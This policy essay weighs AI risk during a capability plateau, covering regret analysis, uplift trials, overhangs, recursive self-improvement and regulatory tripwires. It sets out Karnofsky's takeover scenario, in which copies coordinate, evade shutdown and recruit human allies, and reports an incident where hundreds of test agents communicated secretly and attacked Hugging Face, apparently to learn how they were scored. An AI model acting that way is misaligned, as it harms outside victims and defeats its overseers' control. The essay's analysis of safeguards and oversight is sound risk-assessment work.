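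This is a strong argument against using one number to justify a costly restriction. Suppose a precaution would prevent a quarter of the extinction risk, and the loss from extinction would be 200 times the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 per cent, which is below the median AI expert's estimate but above the median forecasting expert's. If the precaution cost a twenty-fifth as much, the threshold would be 0.08 per cent, which is below both estimates. The estimates may therefore be good enough to decide whether to take the less costly precaution, even though they are too unreliable to decide on the more costly one.

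The AI Futures Project criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's related idea that some risks are "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor give nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that forecasts of nuclear war vary widely too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one that differed tenfold. The paper concedes that the risk from AI is harder to estimate, but argues that this is only a difference of degree.

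The essay's main example is early March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because predictions of a global pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The example somewhat favours the essay's argument, since there had been pandemics before, and the essay admits that other scares came to nothing. But the example supports the more modest point that waiting for research to settle a question makes sense only if the answer will arrive before the harm does.

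Doing nothing also relies on a probability, even if it is never stated. A government that rejects a precaution justified only when the risk is at least 2 per cent is acting as if the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict other people bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a ban on downloadable models but much less so for spending on better hospital security, which restricts nobody.

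### Choosing without trusted probabilities

Robust decision-making is a family of methods for choosing policies without reliable probabilities. Analysts list many possible futures, work out how each policy would perform in each one, and look for a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all of them. They then search for conditions in which that policy would fail and try to revise it to handle them.

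One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy. In this invented example, modest safeguards impose a burden of 1 unit and prevent a quarter of a 200-unit loss. Drastic restrictions impose a burden of 10 units, and they halve the loss if they work but increase it by a fifth if they backfire.

| Policy | Total cost if the plateau lasts | If it fails and restrictions would work | If it fails and restrictions would backfire | Largest regret |
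|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 | 90 |
| Modest safeguards | 1 | 151 | 151 | 41 |
| Drastic restrictions | 10 | 110 | 250 | 99 |

Modest safeguards have the smallest maximum regret, at 41 units. They are never much worse than the best policy while the plateau lasts, and they still help if it ends.

But the result depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out the one in which restrictions backfire, drastic restrictions rank first by a wide margin, with a maximum regret of only 10. They also rank first if they prevent 90 per cent of the loss when they work, even with that future included. Minimising the largest regret gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one. The method replaces an argument about probabilities with one about which futures to consider, though the second argument may be easier to have in public.

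Even the list of futures may be incomplete. *AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) describes decisions in which people haven't identified all the consequences or options, or can't agree where the problem begins and ends. The paper is about governments that use machine learning to make decisions, but the description fits catastrophic risk at least as well.

### Whether drastic measures increase the danger

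Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping AI out of dangerous hands depends on a single point of control. If a technical breakthrough made capable models much cheaper to train, that control could fail suddenly, and the damage would be greater in a society that had neglected its other defences. They also worry about concentrated power.

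Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk from AI if nobody can estimate that risk. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Englander is right on both points. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a plausible way for restrictions to backfire but don't show that the harm would outweigh the benefits. And a policy chosen because it does some good when the risk is small could be far too weak when the risk is large. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against restrictions that are meant to be permanent and that replace other defences.

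Temporary restrictions are easier to justify. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner treats the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. A restriction that lengthens the buffer by six months helps only if defenders use the time. If capability levels off, defenders could finish preparing, because better models wouldn't keep bringing new dangers.

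### Catastrophe without superhuman ability

The calculation so far assumes that the precaution helps only if the plateau fails. Suppose the world can also expect to lose *M* from AI while the plateau lasts, and the precaution prevents the same share of that loss. The precaution is then worthwhile when *r*[*pL* + (1 − *p*)*M*] > *C*. With *C* = 1 and *r* = 0.05, any *M* above 20 makes it worthwhile even for someone certain that the plateau will last.

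Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gives a reason to think *M* could be large. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. The argument has roughly six steps:

1. One AI system can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
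2. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner can run a huge number of copies.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, so their number grows.
4. The copies work together to take power away from people.
5. Enough of them survive attempts to shut them down.
6. A coordinated population that large, with skills like those of people, could defeat everyone else.

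A plateau near human level would make the first step at least approximately true. But Karnofsky assumes that each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Taking power would also be a very long project, and current systems are weakest at long projects. The argument would be considerably less convincing if AI levelled off at the ability of an ordinary trained worker, with gaps in planning, than if it levelled off near the best experts.

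For the second step, Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which imply that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That number of copies is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies is the number of operations used for training divided by the number one copy uses in a year. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and a copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, the answer is 10³⁰/(10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷), or about 320 million. If training takes only 10²⁷ operations, the legal cap Aguirre proposes, it is about 320,000. These inputs are illustrative, but the result varies widely with the amount of training. Human-level ability alone therefore doesn't determine the initial number of copies, though that number could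 grow quickly as companies bought more chips.

Speed makes the copies harder to supervise. If the same computing power ran 6.4 million copies at 50 times human speed instead of 320 million at human speed, they would do the same amount of work. But fewer copies would have to coordinate, and they could finish a plan that would take people a year in about a week.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Karnofsky assumes in this essay. He asks readers to imagine that systems want to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the reasons for later. His argument is therefore about how much damage AI could do if it turned against people, and he doesn't estimate how likely that is. Even so, he thinks that if a technology could end civilisation by trying, its makers should have to explain why it won't try.

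An obvious objection to the fifth step is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects companies to have built them into the whole economy by then. He also thinks some copies could win human allies or hide their activity on a company's computers. He similarly answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by saying that they could pay or persuade people to act for them and might already be operating machines.

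This is plausible for a society that has let AI run nearly everything without preparing to do without it. It is less plausible if operators can quickly shut down large groups of copies and have practised doing so. Data centres need electricity, cooling and repairs, which people still largely provide. So the fifth step depends heavily on choices people make before any crisis.

Others object that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single group of systems could dominate. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the systems cooperate against people. He is right that dividing power among many owners isn't enough, but systems from different developers might have conflicting aims or report each other. Copies of one model seem more likely to cooperate, which is a reason not to let a single model run everything or guard itself.

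He also expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. Rebels often avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to act together, so a country can go from peace to civil war quickly.

### Evidence on biology

Some people worry more about human attackers who use AI than about AI systems acting on their own. For human misuse, the capability that matters is how much a system helps someone do harm, which researchers call uplift.

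In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. They attempted a series of real laboratory tasks that together represented skills an attacker might need.

The main result was null. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

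The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. It fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information. But only nine people completed the series, so the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and the upper end would be nearly double the rate without AI.

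It also provides little evidence about a plateau that begins with much better models, or about people who already have scientific training. Testing those cases would require new trials, since the models Hong and colleagues used were already old when their results came out.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence is more worrying for cyberattacks, because an AI system can carry out much of the work itself. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated from METR's data that the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, or increasing about sevenfold each year. Recent models also exceeded the earlier trend on AISI's own cyber tasks.

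A plateau would stop this growth but leave the existing abilities in place, and attackers could keep running more copies. Most of AISI's tests use simulated targets, which may be easier to break into than real organisations with people watching for intruders. So the test results alone don't show how much damage such systems could do.

Some evidence comes from a real attack in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of a large group of agents and some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

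The incident bears directly on Karnofsky's fourth step. The agents coordinated in large numbers without anyone asking them to, and the barriers between them failed. None of this required any agent to be more capable than a good human hacker. But the agents' aims were much less alarming than the ones he imagines. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. About 500 agents didn't take part.

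The human response to the attack gives some support to each side. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A week is a long time if the attackers are fast and mean to cause serious harm. But the warning sign did lead to action, at least when the incident was embarrassing and public. OpenAI then contained the agents, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks.

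This is better treated as evidence about negligence than as a small version of an AI takeover. A company ran a large group of capable agents behind barriers that didn't work, and it could do the same with more agents during a plateau.

### Safeguards that a plateau leaves necessary

Some safeguards would reduce harm both during a plateau and after it ends. This table is a judgement based on the arguments and incidents above. Nobody has measured how well most of these safeguards work.

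| Safeguard | Use while the plateau lasts | Use if the plateau fails | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested barriers between agents, and records of their messages | Makes it harder for copies to coordinate in secret | Same, though more capable agents may find a way round | Slower and costlier work |
| Practised shutdown of large groups of agents | Limits damage from misuse or a runaway group | Gives people a chance to act early | Interruptions to services that rely on AI |
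| Protection of model files against theft | Keeps attackers from running copies without safeguards | More valuable, since the files are more dangerous | Less access for outside researchers |
| Screening of biological orders and repair of software flaws | Stops attackers whatever model they use | Helps against familiar kinds of attack | Delays and expense for legitimate users |
| Permanent limits on training or on downloadable models | Little, since weaker models catch up | Possibly large, if the limits hold | Concentrated power; sudden harm if they fail |

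The barriers and shutdown arrangements should come first. They are a much smaller burden than stopping AI development, the case for them doesn't depend on a contested probability, and the Hugging Face attack shows that a leading developer didn't have adequate barriers. Companies should have outsiders test the barriers with large groups of agents, because barriers that contain ten agents may not contain 1,200.

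Hospitals and banks also need to be able to survive shutting their agents down. Managers will hesitate to switch off a misbehaving group if doing so would stop payments or patient care, so organisations that depend on AI need a way to work without it for at least a few days.

Permanent limits need much better justification than the other safeguards do. Most of their benefit depends on the plateau ending, and they could do serious harm either way. A government that is confident of a plateau could reasonably decline to impose them while still requiring everything else in the table. The case for limits would be stronger if new trials found large biological uplift, or if agents escaped well-tested barriers instead of weak ones.

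## The objection from sudden advances after a plateau

Most of the benefit of permanent limits on AI would come after a plateau ended, so it matters how plateaus end. If AI started improving again at its old pace, regulators would have about as much time to respond as they do now. If it made several years' progress in a few months, rules written for stable systems would apply to systems that nobody had examined. Such a jump could come from a new method, resources that had built up during the plateau, or AI systems that speed up AI research.

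### A new method

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects language models to level off before they can transform the world. In 2023 he explained that this gave him little comfort because researchers can turn to other methods if one stalls. AI looks very different than it did 10 or 20 years ago, and he thinks another 10 or 20 years is more than enough time to invent, refine and scale up a new technique. He felt confident only about the following year or two.

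Even a small yearly chance of a breakthrough adds up over time. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance each year of finding a method that ends the plateau, their chance of finding it is 19 per cent within four years, 40 per cent within ten and 64 per cent within twenty. The 5 per cent is invented, but anyone who expects a plateau to last for decades must believe the true figure is very low.

Byrnes also doubts that a new method would need many chips. He estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good AI chip, so a training run no larger than GPT-4's might be enough with better algorithms. Developers could then use the method with the data centres they already had.

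One of Byrnes's readers objected that AI algorithms usually improve through many small steps, so a single insight is unlikely to change much. Byrnes considered the speed of AI takeoff a separate topic and declined to discuss it. Another commenter replied that deep learning, the approach behind current systems, had developed quickly through many small steps. Byrnes's argument is therefore good evidence that a plateau could end within years, but weaker evidence that it would end overnight.

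In June 2026 he added that he regretted using the word "plateau". He now says that language models may keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. If so, those weaknesses make current systems manageable, and a method that fixed them could quickly have a large effect. A system that was superhuman at mathematics but lost track of long projects would become far more useful, and more dangerous, if it learned to finish them.

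A new method could also make old safeguards less relevant. Leicht points out that deep learning is much harder to inspect than earlier, simple decision-making programs, but doesn't seem to pursue a fixed goal in the crude way that some early writers feared. The next method may have different dangers, and years of testing language models might not prepare anyone for them.

### What builds up during a plateau

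Leicht distinguishes between an overhang of resources and an overhang of adoption. Resources such as chips, energy and skilled people can keep accumulating because many industries want them. In his example, if developers had invented today's language models when computing power was 100 times cheaper, they could have scaled the models up much faster, leaving less time to study the risks.

Effective computing power combines the amount of computing with how efficiently the training method uses it. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, it reaches about 4 times its original level after four years (1.4⁴ ≈ 3.8), compared with 81 times if it grows 3-fold a year. Developers would get the lower rate from chips whose performance for a given price doubled every two years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the higher rate for improvements in training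 methods, though the estimates it cites range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold.

They also estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in effective computing power has added about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, we can use this estimate to convert an overhang roughly into years of progress.

| Yearly growth in effective computing power | Increase after four years | Points on Epoch's index | Time to gain those points at the recent pace |
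|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (cheaper chips) | 4-fold | 9 | 7 to 8 months |
| 3-fold (better methods) | 81-fold | 29 | 2 years |
| 4.2-fold (both) | About 310-fold | 37 | 2 years 8 months |

By this estimate, using up a four-year overhang would recover at most about two thirds of the progress lost to the plateau. Recovering that much in a few months would still be a very large advance. But the conversion is only a guide, because it uses data from a period when more computing power reliably produced better models, and that relationship no longer holds on a plateau. A new method might get much more or much less from the same resources.

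Developers would also need the resources. If the plateau began because investors lost patience, fewer people would have been buying chips or paying researchers to improve training methods. If it began for technical reasons while the AI business kept growing, the chips would exist but would be in use running copies of current models. A developer could move them to training within weeks, but it would have to turn customers away.

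Adoption is different because it determines how quickly a new model affects the world once it exists. Leicht notes that the weaknesses of early language models did little harm because few people relied on them. After a long plateau, businesses would have connected AI to their payments, records and machinery, and their staff would be used to trusting it. A developer could then replace the old model with a far more capable one in an ordinary software update, and the new model would have every permission customers had given the old one.

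The two kinds of overhang call for different precautions. Monitoring large training runs helps with the overhang in resources but not with inherited permissions. A bank can deal with inherited permissions itself by giving each new model limited access at first, as it would a new employee, whatever the previous model was allowed to do.

### AI that speeds up AI research

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and each round of improvement helps the next. In a July note, two members of Cunningham's team at METR (2026) complain that people use the term for anything from the slightest feedback to fully automatic growth. Their paper therefore asks a narrower question, which is when AI progress would keep speeding up even if developers stopped adding people and chips.

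In its simplest form, the answer depends on three quantities:

1. How much more efficient training becomes when research effort (the combined work of people, AI and experiments) rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 1 per cent, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. How much a more efficient method adds to ability. This is the 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain.
3. How much each extra point of ability adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

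Progress speeds up by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, this requires each extra point to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

Suppose researchers make training 10 per cent more efficient. That adds about 0.6 points to the next model. If each point adds 9 per cent to research effort, the better model leads to a further efficiency gain of about 5.6 per cent, the next model to one of about 3 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero. If each point adds 20 per cent instead, the later gains are about 12 per cent, then 14 per cent, and they keep growing.

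The 9 per cent is the paper's rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Over the same period the company's models gained 16 points, which works out at 9 per cent a point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is probably not sustaining its own acceleration yet, but that the effect of each point has been growing.

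An average can hide that growth. If the first eight points each added 3 per cent and the last eight each added 15 per cent, the total would still be nearly fourfold, and the most recent models would already be at the threshold. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points is only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and argues that progress keeps getting harder and needs exponentially more resources to continue at the same pace. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the loop would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The survey of technical workers implies roughly 3.5 to 7 times, which overlaps with Naam's range, so much of the disagreement could be about how much AI really helps researchers.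 Naam accepts that better data could change his mind and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4, where Claude leads and a person supervises, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

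This is a remarkable change in six months, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the pace still depended on the hardest quarter. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that does not imply that its models are improving eight times as fast. Anthropic has said that it has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

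That finding is reassuring about the past, but the same kind of measurement would be slow to reveal a new acceleration. A developer improving at 14 points a year gains 3.5 points in three months, or 7 if the pace doubles. The 3.5-point difference could easily come from the choice of tests or the timing of a release, so it might take most of a year to be sure that the doubling was real and would last.

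Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two problems with the index, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. Outsiders can also check only part of the evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

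### Could this loop end a plateau?

If language models had hit a ceiling, more efficient training would make them cheaper to train but no more capable, so the second of these three quantities would be close to zero. Recursive self-improvement is therefore less likely to end a plateau than to make progress sudden once something else has ended it.

A plateau near human level weakens this conclusion because developers could run more and more copies of a competent researcher, and some could look for the new method. Total research effort would keep growing even though no single copy got any better. If one copy succeeded, the others could immediately start improving on the discovery.

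Progress could also come in a short spurt. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. If it makes that stage 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further gains would then be tiny until somebody improved the first stage. Other improvements have low limits. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

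Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration is likely to come first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and might stay there. But they describe how it could spread. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which would help with everything else.

### How often technology jumps

A discontinuity is an advance far larger than the previous trend would have produced in the same time. In 2020, AI Impacts published a survey of just under 40 technological trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The survey found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century's progress at the earlier rate, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Another 53 events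 produced smaller jumps, or jumps from a trend too unclear to judge.

The researchers chose many of these trends because someone suspected they contained a jump, so the sample probably overstates how common jumps are. Even so, the average trend had only about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, the chance of one in any five-year period is about 0.5 per cent.

It would be a mistake to apply that figure directly to a plateau in AI. Many of the trends concern large physical objects and stretch back centuries, whereas people can copy and change software in hours. The measure also makes ordinary gains look large when the earlier trend is nearly flat. If the best systems gained one point a year on Epoch's index during a plateau, a sudden gain of ten points would count as ten years' progress, even though it takes less than nine months at the recent pace. Almost any real end to a plateau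 would count as a discontinuity by this measure, so regulators should care more about how far and how fast ability rises than about how the rise compares with the years before.

The survey does support the modest conclusion that large jumps are unusual but do happen, often when someone uses a new physical principle or a new kind of machine. A new AI method would be a more plausible cause of such a jump than further refinement of an old one.

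### Scores, abilities and effects

A jump in a test score doesn't necessarily mean a jump in ability. Suppose a system must get all ten steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 35 to 90 per cent. The score leaps even though the system has only become steadily more reliable. Better supporting software can have the same effect, as with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. A jump in ability can also fail to show up in a score if models already pass the test.

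Even a real jump in ability may have little effect at first. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, about nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, even though AI systems had improved greatly in that time.

The effects of AI can also increase suddenly when its abilities haven't improved. If a developer cuts the price of a system by 90%, or releases for free a system that only a few customers could use before, many more people can do harm with it the next day. A regulator who tracked only the best systems' test scores would miss this. Each kind of jump therefore needs its own measurement. Test scores are the easiest measurement to obtain, but they are also the least informative.

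### What might slow the effects

People who doubt that a plateau would end in sudden upheaval have four main replies. All are plausible, but each depends on something that could change.

One reply is that new ideas about training still have to be tested in experiments on real chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If experiments take up 60 per cent of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest, even instant thinking would make the project only about 1.7 times as fast. People can also be a bottleneck, as human code review already is at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

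Thinking might partly replace experiments if better researchers choose fewer, more informative ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. A later paper that both co-wrote calls the results inconclusive. The reply that compute for experiments would limit progress would fail if results from small experiments reliably carried over to large models, or if developers already had more chips than their experiments needed (an overhang).

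Physical processes are also slow. A drug trial takes years however quickly AI designs the drug, and a factory has to wait for concrete and machinery. Even data centres need building permission, and at least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. But these delays slow many of AI's benefits more than some of its dangers. Cyberattacks, fraud and model theft need no new buildings, so the reply fails wherever AI can do serious harm through equipment already connected to it.

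Adoption usually takes time because organisations have to change how they work. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster model improvement from wider social and economic effects, and suggests that many barriers to those effects would be harder for better models to overcome than people assume. Hospitals, for example, would still need to establish who was responsible for a mistake. After a long plateau, though, many organisations would have already done that work, and a more capable model could arrive as an update. Attackers would not wait for approval, and a developer could use its best model internally from the first day.

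The last reply is that warning signs will appear first. Some probably would, since a new method has to work in small experiments before anyone scales it up. A sudden advance would also not come as a complete surprise. In a study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with an outstanding record gave 8 per cent.

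But people outside the company have to see the signs, agree on what they mean and have time to act. METR's July note considers shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It concludes that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If even researchers with deep access to a company can't agree on how to read the evidence, politicians are unlikely to act on it unless they have decided beforehand what evidence would justify acting.

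### How a tripwire works

A tripwire is an observation, specified in advance, that triggers stricter rules. It lets a government keep lighter rules during a plateau without having to win the argument for stricter ones again when the plateau ends. A complete tripwire has five parts. The examples here are untested suggestions.

| Part | What it settles in advance | Example for a plateau |
|---|---|---|
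| Indicator | What to watch | Scores of each developer's best internal model on private tests |
| Threshold | How large a change matters | A rise of 5 points on a scale like Epoch's |
| Measurement interval | How often to look | Every two weeks |
| Prepared response | What happens next | New models can't inherit old models' permissions until outsiders have tested them |
| Authority | Who can order it | A named regulator, for 60 days, renewable only with published reasons |

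A plateau makes the threshold easier to choose. While AI scores are rising 14 points a year, a 5-point rise is about four months of ordinary progress, and a regulator learns very little from it. After two years of flat scores, the same rise is a clear sign that something has changed. A sensitive tripwire would therefore cause fewer false alarms on a plateau than it would now.

The interval between tests matters as much as the threshold. Suppose that on a plateau, the best systems can complete tasks that take a person 100 hours. A regulator wants stricter rules in force before systems reach 800 hours, and sets the tripwire at 160. It tests systems every three months, takes a month to analyse the results and needs two more months to impose the rules. In the worst case, a system passes 160 hours the day after a test, and the rules take effect six months later.

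If task length doubles every four months, systems will have reached about 450 hours by then (160 × 2^1.5), and the tripwire will have worked. If it doubles every month, they will have reached 10,240 hours (160 × 2^6), or about five years of full-time work, and the rules will come far too late.

To solve this, the regulator has to shorten the delay. If testing, analysis and response took a month in total, systems would reach only 320 hours before the rules applied. Lowering the threshold wouldn't work. To be safe with monthly doubling, the regulator would have to set it at 12.5 hours (800/2⁶), which systems had already passed before the plateau began, so the tripwire would be permanently triggered.

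Delays of several months are realistic. The public learned of the rise in Anthropic's index only in mid-September, although the index had probably passed 10 per cent by June. Faster measurement is possible, at least inside a company. Anthropic says that a monitor checks every action by its roughly 30,000 research and engineering agents before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. The monitor looks for dangerous actions, but a company with such records could also report weekly how much research its agents were leading.

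One possible response comes from the Institute for Progress, which proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. A company that passed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff either to spreading existing AI more widely or to making automated research safer. This is less drastic than a ban and therefore easier to agree on in advance. But spreading existing AI more widely would add to the adoption overhang, so the next advance would take effect faster. Making the research safer therefore seems clearly better for this purpose.

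### Thresholds for training compute

The laws that come closest to tripwires mostly base their thresholds on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, and must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models above 10²⁶ operations. California also counts the computing power used for later training, such as reinforcement learning.

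These thresholds can apply before a model exists, because developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before they start it. The amount of computing power is also harder to dispute than a judgement of how dangerous a model is. By the five-part standard, the EU law does well on response and authority.

Training compute is a poor indicator that a plateau is ending. A new method might need less compute than the old one, and recursive self-improvement consists largely of getting more from the same amount. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. At 1.4-fold a year, it would take about 2.6 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's. Training compute also doesn't measure gains that come from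 outside the model.

A threshold that every leading model has passed also can't show that anything has changed. Regulators can still use it to decide who has to follow the rules, much as they use a weight limit to decide which lorries need a special licence. It may not have been meant to warn of new advances, but governments shouldn't assume that they already have something that does.

The EU's rules partly address this problem. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users. This makes the EU's rules more adaptable than California's, provided the Commission learns about the model in time. California requires a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An annual review followed by a vote would be much too slow for the advance in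 the worked example.

Governments should keep these thresholds and add a second criterion for which systems the rules cover, based on what a system can do. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assess what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, rather than its absolute limit. They also recommend forecasting how much unused capability has built up. Both would help a regulator spot a small model that had become dangerous.

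### Anthropic's pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained something close to a full tripwire, a promise to pause development if the company's models became too dangerous for its safeguards. That month Anthropic rewrote the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

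There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one developer stops while equally capable rivals continue, the world gets the same dangerous systems a little later, possibly from a less careful company. The old promise might also have been broken under pressure, and a promise nobody expects a company to keep is a poor basis for public policy.

However, the new policy is a weaker tripwire in the most important cases. Anthropic's response used to depend on the model and its safeguards, which the company could examine. It now also depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which the company can only estimate because its rivals keep their best models secret. If Anthropic discovered a new method alone, it might have a large lead and could still pause. But if several companies made the same advance within weeks of each other, as they might with an overhang of chips, none of them would have a lead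 or have promised to stop.

The risk reports improve measurement, but their usefulness depends on measuring the right thing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. A tripwire set at full automation might therefore trigger only after most of the acceleration has happened. METR also doubted how far staff surveys could be relied on, since people find it hard to judge how much AI is helping them.

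A government could fix the competitive problem, which a company can't do by rewriting its own policy. It could pass a law requiring the same response from every developer at once, so that none would fall behind its competitors by complying. It would need to pass the law during the plateau, before any model triggered the requirement.
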